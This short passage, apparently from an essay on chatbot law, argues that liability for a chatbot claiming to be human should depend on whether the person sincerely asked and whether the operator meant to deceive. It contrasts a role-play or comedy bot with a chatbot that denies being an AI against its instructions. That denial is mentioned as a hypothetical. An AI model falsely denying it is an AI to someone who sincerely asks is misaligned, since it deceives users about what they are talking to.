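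If the group had told the chatbot to admit that it was an AI and it denied this anyway, the group would not have intended the lie and should not be punished for the first such mistake. But a chatbot keeps a record of its conversations, and a group that read the denials and left it running would struggle to claim that they were accidental.

The comedy website's bot might give the same answer, "Yes, I'm typing this between meetings", perhaps with an absurd detail added. Its visitors chose to play along, and a reasonable visitor would not believe the answer. A user who asks a chatbot to play the mayor and stay in character is not deceived when it does. The law should therefore consider whether the person asking sincerely wanted to know and whether the operator meant the answer to be believed, rather than ban chatbots from ever saying they are human.
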